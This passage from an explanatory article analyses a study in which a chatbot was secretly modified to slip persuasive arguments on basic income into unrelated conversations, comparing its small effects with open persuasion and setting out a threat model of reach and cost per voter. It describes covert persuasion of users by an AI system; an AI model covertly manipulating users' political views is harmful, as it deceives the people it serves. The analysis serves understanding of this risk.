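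Low exposure is only part of the explanation. On a broader measure of opinion, the hidden arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Using the modified chatbot made people 51 percentage points more likely to receive a relevant argument, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark in a chat about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

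The timing also favored the open conversation, because users gave their opinions right after it, while some had seen the hidden arguments weeks earlier. Among users who had an opening for a hidden argument in the last day, the hidden arguments had a larger effect, 0.10 standard deviations, but this was still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

Users of the chatbot modified to persuade covertly were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. The company could also train a model specifically for covert persuasion, which Velez and colleagues did not try. Their participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so the hidden arguments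 might have been even less persuasive on a more familiar issue.

### The route to the voter

A threat model for political persuasion therefore has to include how the message reaches people. A company that secretly alters its chatbot already has an audience, but it has few opportunities to persuade them. A campaign that openly invites voters to debate a chatbot persuades more strongly, but it only affects the voters who accept.

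Suppose a campaign can contact a million voters (all figures here are invented). If they all see an ad and it persuades 1% of them, it wins over 10,000 people. If instead 2% accept an invitation to talk to a chatbot and it persuades 20% of those, it wins over only 4,000, even though it is 20 times as persuasive per person.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of getting people's attention. They still judged traditional methods much easier to use on a large scale. Chatbots have since become more persuasive, which should lower their cost per voter, but attention may still be scarce. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.
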